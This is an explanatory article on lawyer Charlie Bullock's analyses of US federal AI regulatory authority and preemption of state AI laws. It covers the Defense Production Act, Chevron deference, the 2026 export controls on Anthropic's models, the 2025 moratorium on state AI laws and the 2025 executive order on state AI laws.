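# Charlie Bullock on federal preemption of state AI laws and regulatory authority

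## Who is Charlie Bullock, and what does he say federal agencies can already do about AI?

Charlie Bullock is a lawyer who writes about the powers of Congress, federal agencies and the states to regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. He works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and advises state and federal policymakers. He earned his law degree at Yale, where he was an editor of the Yale Journal on Regulation. LawAI's staff page, *Charlie Bullock*, lists his recent subjects as federal preemption of state AI laws, legal protection for AI whistleblowers, and what the end of "Chevron deference", a rule that favored agencies in court, means for AI regulation. AI Frontiers' *Charlie Bullock*, the author page for an essay he published on July 6, 2026, lists him as a senior research fellow. By November LawAI listed him as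 senior policy director, so he was probably promoted in the second half of that year.

His subject matters because Congress has passed little AI legislation, while some states have passed their own. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, require transparency from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether such laws last depends largely on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause.

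Preemption is *express* when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. *Field* preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state laws, even ones that agree with federal law. The textbook example is the registration of foreign nationals. *Conflict* preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and the federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Much of the litigation is about obstruction, because judges have to decide what those goals were.

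A valid federal regulation can displace state law just as a statute can. But an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, and the president cannot enlarge them by executive order. The Supreme Court applied this to preemption in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), holding that an agency cannot override a state's law unless Congress has given it power to act. So a survey of what agencies can already do about AI also shows roughly where they might try to preempt state law, although Bullock's first long survey was about safety rather than the states.

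### The 2024 memo

That survey is a LawAI working paper of July 2024, for which Bullock was the corresponding author. His co-authors were Suzanne Van Arsdale, Mackenzie Arnold, Matthijs Maas and Christoph Winter. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked how much of a national licensing system for AI the government could build without a new statute. They called such a system "AI Oversight" and defined it as three powers:

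1. to track and license the hardware for making frontier AI systems;
2. to track and license the creation of those systems;
3. to license their dissemination.

They concluded that existing law could not supply all this, and added that a president should almost never create a licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress. The rest of the memo is about the parts that existing law might supply. They deliberately included even powers that they thought the government would probably never use.

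The table below condenses their ranking, with the most relevant powers first. The estimates are of how likely the government was to *use* a power for AI Oversight. The authors declined to estimate how likely it was to win in court because too much would depend on the details.

| Existing power | What it allows | Likelihood of use, according to Bullock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Collecting information from industry; approving voluntary agreements | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
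| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting chosen contracts first; allocating resources | Reasonably likely |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Subsidies, loans and purchases | Reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Licenses for exports, including software and data | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Limits on foreign transactions in a declared emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
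| Communications Act, § 606(c) | Closing or seizing electronic devices in an emergency | Unlikely |
| Federal funding conditions | Rules attached to contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission powers | Action against unfair or deceptive practices; industry studies | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Review of foreign investments | Blocking or unwinding deals | Unlikely directly; could help |
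| Atomic Energy Act | Secrecy for nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| Copyright and antitrust law | Penalties for some training methods; safe harbors for joint safety work | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Penalties and safeguards for dangerous agents | Unlikely |

### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order

The Defense Production Act (DPA) became law in 1950, during the Korean War. It headed the list partly because the Biden administration was already using it. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models". The companies had to report how they trained and secured the models, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they guarded those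 weights, and how the models did in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Biden's order did not cite the DPA provision behind this demand. Bullock and colleagues identified it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The order's wording closely tracks that section, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the reporting as a survey, which is what Commerce has usually used section 705 for. By late January 2024, Commerce had announced on social media that the reports had begun, but it had published no rule and almost no details.

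Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists objected that the DPA exists to promote production, not to restrict it, and that AI was no national emergency. The memo, which has five authors, calls these arguments "legally dubious, in this author's opinion" and gives its reasons in a footnote. Section 705 requires only that the president think the information necessary or appropriate for administering the act, not that there be an emergency. At most, this means the information must bear on "national defense", a term Congress has broadened to include the protection of critical infrastructure, among other things. On production, the memo treats safety testing as part of sophisticated manufacturing, like injection molding. It cites a 2018 Commerce study of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain, conducted under section 705, that spent more than ten pages on physical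 and cyber security.

The answer on emergencies is persuasive because it rests on the text. The C-17 comparison is weaker, because the Air Force buys C-17s, while most customers for frontier models are civilians. But the objection about restricting production has a simpler flaw, since section 4.2 required companies to report and did not forbid them to build anything.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who would rather apply existing law to AI than pass sweeping new statutes, agreed that this was legal. In Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published in July 2024, he wrote that the DPA "unambiguously allows" the government to require basic reports on training runs above 10^26 computing operations. But he worried that companies and Commerce officials were dealing with each other by email, and that an official might go on to suggest that a company hold back a model until after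 an election. Only the company could sue, and Ball was not sure on what grounds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, in *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had raised a broader doubt based on the "major questions doctrine", under which courts want clear authorization from Congress before an agency uses an old statute for something new and highly consequential. The memo's footnote on the two political objections does not address this one.

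Bullock and his co-authors also had reservations about Biden's order. Earlier surveys under section 705 had each examined an industry at one moment, whereas the order set up reporting with no end date. President George H.W. Bush had complained in 1992 that even ordinary peacetime surveys intruded on American businesses. His remark is not legally binding, but Bullock and his co-authors took it as a sign that the 2023 order was aggressive by historical standards and raised "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach".

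No court settled the matter. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a formal rule under the DPA that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on returning to office in January 2025.

### Title I and the Pentagon's threat

Title I of the DPA is a stronger tool. It lets the president require a company to put certain contracts ahead of all others (the "priorities" power) and allocate materials, services and facilities (the "allocations" power). Bullock and colleagues sketched how this might become a partial licensing system: Commerce could allocate scarce chips to companies that met its safety requirements, or order companies that didn't to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. They thought such a system unlikely, though in their table they rated some use of Title I "reasonably likely". No president had used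 the allocations power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the priorities power to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, which is what Congress designed it for.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, unless it opened its technology to unrestricted military use. Anthropic was refusing to allow its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), lawyers said that a company can turn down a priority order for something it does not already make. Bullock pointed out that the government might try to overrule the refusal. According to the 2024 memo, the right to refuse comes from Commerce's regulations rather than the act itself,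 so the president could try to get around it by executive order, although one scholar the memo cites thought the act unclear on this point. Bullock expected a lawsuit if neither side gave way, but did not predict who would win. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator expected the government to lose. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded, and that the act's ambiguities "cut both ways".

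The threat fits poorly with the memo's remark that recent administrations had hesitated to use Title I fully. But Hegseth wanted more of Anthropic's product, not less, so the threat doesn't test the licensing idea.

The DPA is also less permanent than the other powers on the list. The memo noted that most of it was due to expire in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that those provisions lapsed from October to November 2025 and were then extended, first to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, 2026. Section 705 and the main Title I powers depend on these renewals, but Section 708 does not. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements approved by the government. Bullock and colleagues thought AI companies might use it to share safety research or even to agree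 on a pace for larger training runs.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Senate had no companion bill in mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the bill became law with that limit, a president who wanted to ration chips by safety record would first have to declare an emergency, and opponents could argue with some legal force that AI is not an emergency.

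### Emergency powers, federal money and consumer protection

Some of the other powers are broader on paper than the DPA, but each has a gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or block transactions involving foreigners after declaring an emergency that originates abroad. Biden's order relied on it to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who might be training powerful models. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the web version of the memo, Bullock and his co-authors suggested that the government could make safety evaluations a condition of selling AI services across the border. But the act exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether that includes model weights.

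The government could also attach AI safety conditions to federal money. Courts let the president set conditions on federal contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement, and the authors expected AI safety conditions to pass that lenient test. Conditions on grants are more doubtful, because the Constitution gives Congress the spending power. A company could avoid either kind of condition by refusing the money.

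The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It has used that phrase to build a body of data security rules through individual settlements, and in several cases it has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. The authors could imagine the commission doing something similar for AI safety as a stopgap. But they doubted that it wanted the job, and a consumer protection agency has little experience with weapons risks.

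### Small electric motors and the end of Chevron deference

All these plans depend on the words of old statutes covering new things, and in June 2024, just before the memo appeared, the Supreme Court changed who decides what those words mean. A month earlier, Bullock had explained what was at stake in a paper he wrote alone, *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024). Under *Chevron* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The paper illustrates this with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower, and a trade association sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower are not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department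 won.

Without *Chevron*, the court would have asked whether the *best* reading of the statute covers motors of 1 to 3 horsepower, and the department might have lost. Agencies would keep only *Skidmore* deference, named after a 1944 case. Bullock thought this hardly counted as deference, because a judge has to consider the agency's view but only has to follow it if it is persuasive.

Bullock expected the end of *Chevron* deference to hurt AI regulation more than most other regulation. Courts had deferred to agencies most readily on technical subjects that change fast, and agencies that wanted to act on AI without new legislation would be relying on old statutes such as the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose "unfair or deceptive" wording dates from 1938. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, as he and most commentators had expected. Hyperdimensional notes that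 the Court itself had not relied on *Chevron* to decide a case since 2016, which suggests the change may be smaller than it looks.

Bullock suggested three ways for Congress to give agencies more room to interpret statutes. It could restore *Chevron* by statute, but he thought that unlikely, given partisan gridlock and the failure of earlier attempts. It could tell courts to defer to agencies on particular provisions. The least controversial option was to expressly give an agency discretion. If a statute lets the Commerce Department define "frontier model" at its discretion, a court decides only whether the department stayed within that discretion, not whether it found the best definition. Conservative and liberal judges both accept this kind of delegation. The *Loper Bright* majority left all three options open because it relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, an ordinary statute, rather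 than the Constitution.

### A test: the order against Fable 5

The hardest case in the 2024 memo was export controls. The Export Administration Regulations require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad, or for showing them to foreigners inside the United States. Under some of these rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without a public rulemaking. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. Bullock and colleagues thought new uses of export controls for AI were likely soon. They asked whether Commerce could forbid a developer to release a model by informing it that the model would help terrorists make biological weapons.

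On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that a newly found way around the models' safeguards would help attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities.

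The memo identified the right agency and the right tool, but it was less accurate about the main legal obstacle. It named the First Amendment, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, but in 2026 lawyers argued mostly about whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote access to cloud software as not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests that members thought Commerce lacked that power.

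Commerce relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. A ban on access by all foreigners goes well beyond those countries. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain" because users see only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack, but he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign access without proof that Anthropic's filters did not work.

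The 2024 memo mentions a separate rule, which Commerce did not use, that forbids Americans to "support" certain weapons programs and foreign military intelligence work. Providing access to a model might sometimes count as support, whether or not it is an export. Commerce would still have had to connect the access to one of those forbidden uses, which is hard to do for every foreign user at once.

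Like the dispute over small motors, this one is about the meaning of a word, in this case "export". But *Loper Bright* may help a challenger less here, because the export control statute exempts Commerce's actions from the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

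Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26, then lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial, but Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export license, and both models were cleared. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic promised in return to alert the government to malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models.

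The memo's answer of "no" still holds, because one letter to one company doesn't amount to tracking chips or licensing training runs. But the memo's statement that such letters give Commerce "a degree of control" now looks like an understatement, since a single letter took two of the most capable models in the world off the market in an evening.

The letter also affects companies that never receive one. An executive order of June 2, 2026 had set up a voluntary system in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary system. He also said that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. In 2024, Ball had worried that officials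 would informally ask a company to hold back a model, and by the time Kessler spoke, something close to that had happened. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the last week of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

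## What did Bullock find wrong with the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws?

Congress can cancel the states' AI laws outright, which none of the powers in the 2024 memo would let a federal agency do. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most of those laws, known as the moratorium. In June, while the Senate was rewriting the ban, Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, a LawAI colleague who also worked on the memo, published three short commentaries predicting how courts would read it. In November, writing alone, Bullock argued that the moratorium had been bad policy regardless of its wording.

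### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the original wording: "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The bill defined an automated decision system as any computation, even ordinary statistics, that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

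The moratorium was in a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule bars provisions in such bills that do not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on them is only incidental to another aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what breaks the rule, and waiving it takes 60 votes. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained where the House text was vulnerable to a Byrd rule challenge. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, both supported the moratorium. Opponents could say that its main effect was to limit the states. Supporters could reply that it accompanied $500 million of spending on AI modernization, or that a single national market would raise tax revenue, but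 a ban on enforcing state laws does not itself spend money.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore attached the moratorium to a grant. Roll Call (2025) reported that his June 5 draft added $500 million to BEAD, the $42.45 billion program of broadband grants to states, and required states to pause their AI rules to qualify. On June 25 he released a new text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". The parliamentarian had already cleared this version, but she reopened her review that week because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake.

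### How much money could a state lose?

Cruz's committee said the pause was voluntary and a state could avoid it by declining the new money. His office added that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, read the text differently. The bill also changed BEAD's rules on "deobligation", the withdrawal of money the government has already committed. Under the new subsection (g), the Commerce Department could "deobligate grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" that broke subsection (q), which contained the pause. Because "grant funds" was not limited to the new money, a state that took any of the $500 million and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose everything it had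 been promised under BEAD. They also saw a risk that if a state declined the new money and Commerce took back its old money for another reason, such as poor performance, the state could get it back only by accepting the pause.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that subsection (p) would freeze every state's broadband money until the state agreed to the pause. Bullock and Arnold thought that (p) covered only new money and that the danger came from (g).

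The parliamentarian finished her review on June 27. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the provision "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million". The Center for American Progress wrote in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that a redraft that day fixed nearly all the BEAD problems it had found. The pause and the deobligation clause now applied only to states that took new money. Two days later, Arnold and Bullock wrote that the text still had not addressed their concerns. Their main concern did remain, since a state that took new money could still lose its old money, but the redraft had removed the risk to states that declined the new money.

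Utah is an example of how the final wording might have worked. According to Cantwell's analysis, Utah had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. The bill set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk purchases. If Commerce had divided the rest among the states in the same proportions as the original program, Utah's share would have been about $3.5 million.

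1. Utah accepts the $3.5 million and must stop enforcing its AI laws until five years after the bill became law.
2. State officials nevertheless fine a company for hiding that its customer service agent is a chatbot. Because the disclosure law singles out AI, the bill's exemptions probably do not protect it.
3. Commerce may now withdraw Utah's original $317 million as well as the $3.5 million. It does not have to.
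4. The company may also ask a court to throw out the fine, if private parties can enforce the pause.

Cruz was right that the final text gave states a choice, since Utah could have kept both its law and its $317 million by turning down the $3.5 million. By June 30 his office was saying that states could lose existing BEAD money only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), which amounts to accepting Bullock and Arnold's main point. Cantwell now argued that the choice was not real, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still had to approve each state's broadband plan and could insist that it include the new money. Without that pressure, a state like Utah would have had little reason to risk $317 million for $3.5 million. Her worry looks more reasonable in hindsight, since a later executive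 order tied leftover BEAD money to state AI laws.

### Could companies sue?

Bullock and Arnold thought private parties could "probably" enforce the pause. Subsection (q) provided that no participating state "may enforce" an AI law. It did not leave enforcement to Commerce, and nothing in the bill made the loss of money the only penalty. Courts had allowed private suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, as in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). An AI company could ask a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable before the state sued, or use the pause as a defense afterward. Either way, a state could be unable to enforce its law even if Commerce did nothing.

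Letting companies that had no part in the grant sue to enforce the pause would have been a second problem under the Byrd rule. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, explained that the pause had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could qualify if the penalty for breaking it was losing the grant, but the companies' right to sue could not. They suggested adding that the only remedy was to withdraw or deny the *new* BEAD money, which would also have solved the first problem.

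Their prediction about lawsuits is weaker than their reading of the deobligation clause. The Airline Deregulation Act binds every state, but the pause bound only states that accepted a grant, so a court might have treated it as a contract between two governments and left the remedy to Commerce. The sentence they proposed would have settled this, but the final draft left it out. They believed the parliamentarian had not ruled on private suits, and the decision Democrats announced concerned only money.

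### The Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of three Republican senators who had publicly opposed the moratorium. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on musicians' voices and likenesses, especially Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to list such laws among its exemptions. Their amendment, in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, exempted any "generally applicable law or regulation" that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI systems, and gave laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's voice as examples.

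That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, warned that the words about burden would probably undo the protection. The ELVIS Act burdens AI companies almost exclusively, because AI is what makes it easy to copy a singer's voice. The comma between the burden test and the last item on the list, "a body of common law", suggests that the test covers the whole list, though supporters might argue that it covers only that item. Applying the test only to common law would also make little sense, because common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately. Even if a court rejected this reading, companies would have had a new argument to use in lawsuits.

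The R Street Institute took the opposite view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It thought the amendment only spelled out what the exemption already covered, and that abuse was more likely to come from states, which would regulate AI under the cover of general laws. States may well have tried that, but it doesn't explain the purpose of the words about burden. Arnold and Bullock gave those words a meaning, and theirs is the more natural reading of the sentence.

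Cantwell's press release of June 30 quoted their argument along with objections from unions, child safety groups and others. Blackburn abandoned the deal that day. She told Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". The LawAI commentary's influence on her decision is hard to judge because many groups were making the same point at once.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Cruz himself voted to remove it and that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The margin therefore overstates how many senators opposed preemption. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

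### What is a "generally applicable" law?

Other preemption proposals have kept the moratorium's exemption for "generally applicable" laws. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025, last updated December 11) wrote that the phrase is supposed to describe a law that does not single out AI. California's SB 53 clearly does single out AI, because its duties fall specifically on AI companies, so a court would probably not call it generally applicable.

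The ELVIS Act is hard to classify because it forbids copying an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, but Tennessee obviously passed it because of AI. Bullock did not predict how a court would classify it. LawAI had found no cases that helped much, and he expected different courts to reach different answers. In June he and Arnold had been more confident about the act, but they were assessing it under the Blackburn amendment, which also required that a law not burden AI disproportionately.

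According to IAPP, the House version exempted general laws that treated AI the same as other systems with "comparable functions". The ELVIS Act, which Blackburn favored, might have qualified, since it treats all voice-copying technology alike. If so, the amendment meant to protect the act left it worse off than the House version did.

Even supporters of the moratorium could misjudge which laws it covered. Frazier and Thierer advised states to strengthen general discrimination laws "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending" rather than write laws about AI discrimination in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so a court might have blocked the law they recommended.

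### Was the moratorium unprecedented?

Bullock's policy objection would have remained even if the moratorium had been better drafted. In *AI Federalism*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Bullock (2025) called the moratorium "completely unprecedented" because it would have displaced a very broad category of state law and replaced it with nothing. He accepted that Congress had done each of these things separately. For instance, federal law displaces nearly all differing state requirements for medical devices, but it replaces them with a detailed federal system.

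Bullock cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as an example of justified deregulation. The Act reduced federal control over fares and routes and barred states from controlling them, but it left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning, pilots' licenses and driving an airplane on a public highway. Bullock argued that a ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes" would have been out of the question.

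Bullock's comparison makes the airline law sound narrower than it is. The law bars state laws "related to" prices, routes and services, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has read those words broadly enough to stop states from enforcing consumer protection laws against airlines. The airline law went further than the moratorium here, because the moratorium would have left most such general laws in force. But the comparison mostly holds, because the airline law covers only one side of the business and the federal Department of Transportation took over protecting passengers, while no federal agency had a similar job for AI.

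Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would have left a vacuum, because federal law and state laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still have applied. That is a fair correction to "nothing", but those laws do not address problems that only AI-specific laws cover, such as what a frontier developer must disclose about its safety testing. As precedents, they cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped multiple and discriminatory taxes on online commerce. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) they added a 2004 law that limited *federal* regulation of commercial human spaceflight. None of these laws came close to barring nearly every state law aimed at a technology.

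Independent research mostly supports Bullock. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and usually does not preempt state law without a federal replacement. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field without a federal scheme that regulates private parties. That might have been a constitutional problem for the House's ban, but a state that accepted a condition on a grant would have had a harder time raising it.

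Bullock used the history of electricity to argue that the moratorium came too early. Homes began to get electric power in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, states took over from 1907, and Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Even then, states kept control of local matters such as licensing electricians and burying power lines. An early ban on state laws that singled out electricity would have left those matters to the federal government, at a time when nobody could have known which of them would be important.

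The electricity analogy works better for uses of AI than for the models. Early power plants served customers a few miles away, so local regulation made sense, whereas a frontier model is sold nationwide from launch. Bullock conceded that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. AI is also spreading much faster than electricity did, so Congress may not have fifty years to work out who should regulate what.

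Frazier and Thierer thought the states were already moving too fast. Legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in a little over four months of 2025, and the two argued that small companies would struggle to comply with dozens of different laws. Bullock replied that most bills never become law and that most that do would not burden developers. The 2024 record supports him. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws that year, most of them narrow, and that only Colorado's imposed significant requirements on AI development generally. But Bullock admitted that early state laws can be hard to undo, which is a reason to preempt them sooner.

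Bullock thought a ban on state AI laws would prevent much of the learning that both sides said they wanted Congress to do before it decided, because nobody would see which state laws worked and which were a nuisance. Frazier and Thierer's "learning period" would have stopped new AI rules while policymakers studied the subject. A ban would also have given Congress less reason to pass a law of its own, since the industry would already have had what it wanted. Bullock's example of a useful bad law was Colorado's, which had built support for federal preemption before it took effect. States could still have passed laws like it under the moratorium, but few legislatures would bother to pass a law they could not enforce for ten years.

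## Can the White House stop state AI laws without Congress?

After the Senate removed the moratorium, the Trump administration tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on November 19, 2025, and on December 11 President Trump signed a very similar one, Executive Order 14365. Bullock published a commentary on each. Both commentaries start from the premise that an executive order gives instructions to federal officials and generally cannot cancel a state law. The December order tells officials to sue states, withhold grants from them, and look for existing federal powers that might displace their laws. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, noted that the order does not claim to preempt state laws itself.

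The signed order was milder than the draft in a few places. The draft criticized both California's SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and called the risk of an AI catastrophe "purely speculative". The signed order criticizes only Colorado's law. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

The signed order also says that the White House's proposal for federal legislation must not preempt otherwise lawful state child safety laws. Bullock pointed out that this exception covers only the proposal. The Justice Department could still sue a state over a child safety law, and agencies could still withhold grants from that state. Some conservative commentators expected officials to leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure, because "child safety" is vague and states could recast many of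 the laws that the White House dislikes as child safety laws.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in federal court. She did so in a January 9 memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). One ground for these lawsuits, quoted from the order in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), was that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This refers to the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law.

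Bullock traced the argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published it in September 2025. The argument is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it nationwide, so it cannot easily follow New York's rules only in New York. Much of the cost of New York's RAISE Act therefore falls on companies and customers in other states, who have no vote there. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, made a similar complaint in a letter, in which they called New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. Andreessen Horowitz added that such laws are unlikely to make anyone much safer, so the burden brings little benefit.

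Supporters of this argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court ruled against Arizona for requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

Bullock relied more on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the state's pork came from elsewhere. He read the majority opinion to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely favors the state's own businesses over outsiders. The RAISE Act easily passes that test because it does not favor New York developers. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, Jed Stiglitz, who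 directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, likewise said it was "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of state laws about safety or bias.

Bullock thought the RAISE Act would survive under *Pike* too. The *Pike* Court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law, and that courts had long accepted local regulation of safety. Whether the RAISE Act makes people safer is a policy question, and he doubted that a federal court would substitute its own judgment for the legislature's. He also mentioned that New York's voters overwhelmingly support the act, but that has little legal weight. He made a better argument about SB 53, which is that it requires safety protocols every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If the RAISE Act mostly requires the same, it imposes little extra burden.

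The Court was more divided in *Ross* than Bullock's summary suggests. Four justices would have let the pork producers pursue their claim under *Pike*, and the passage he quotes about leaving policy choices to elected representatives had only three votes. A challenger could therefore still ask a court to weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits, although a transparency law that costs little to comply with would be a poor one to challenge this way.

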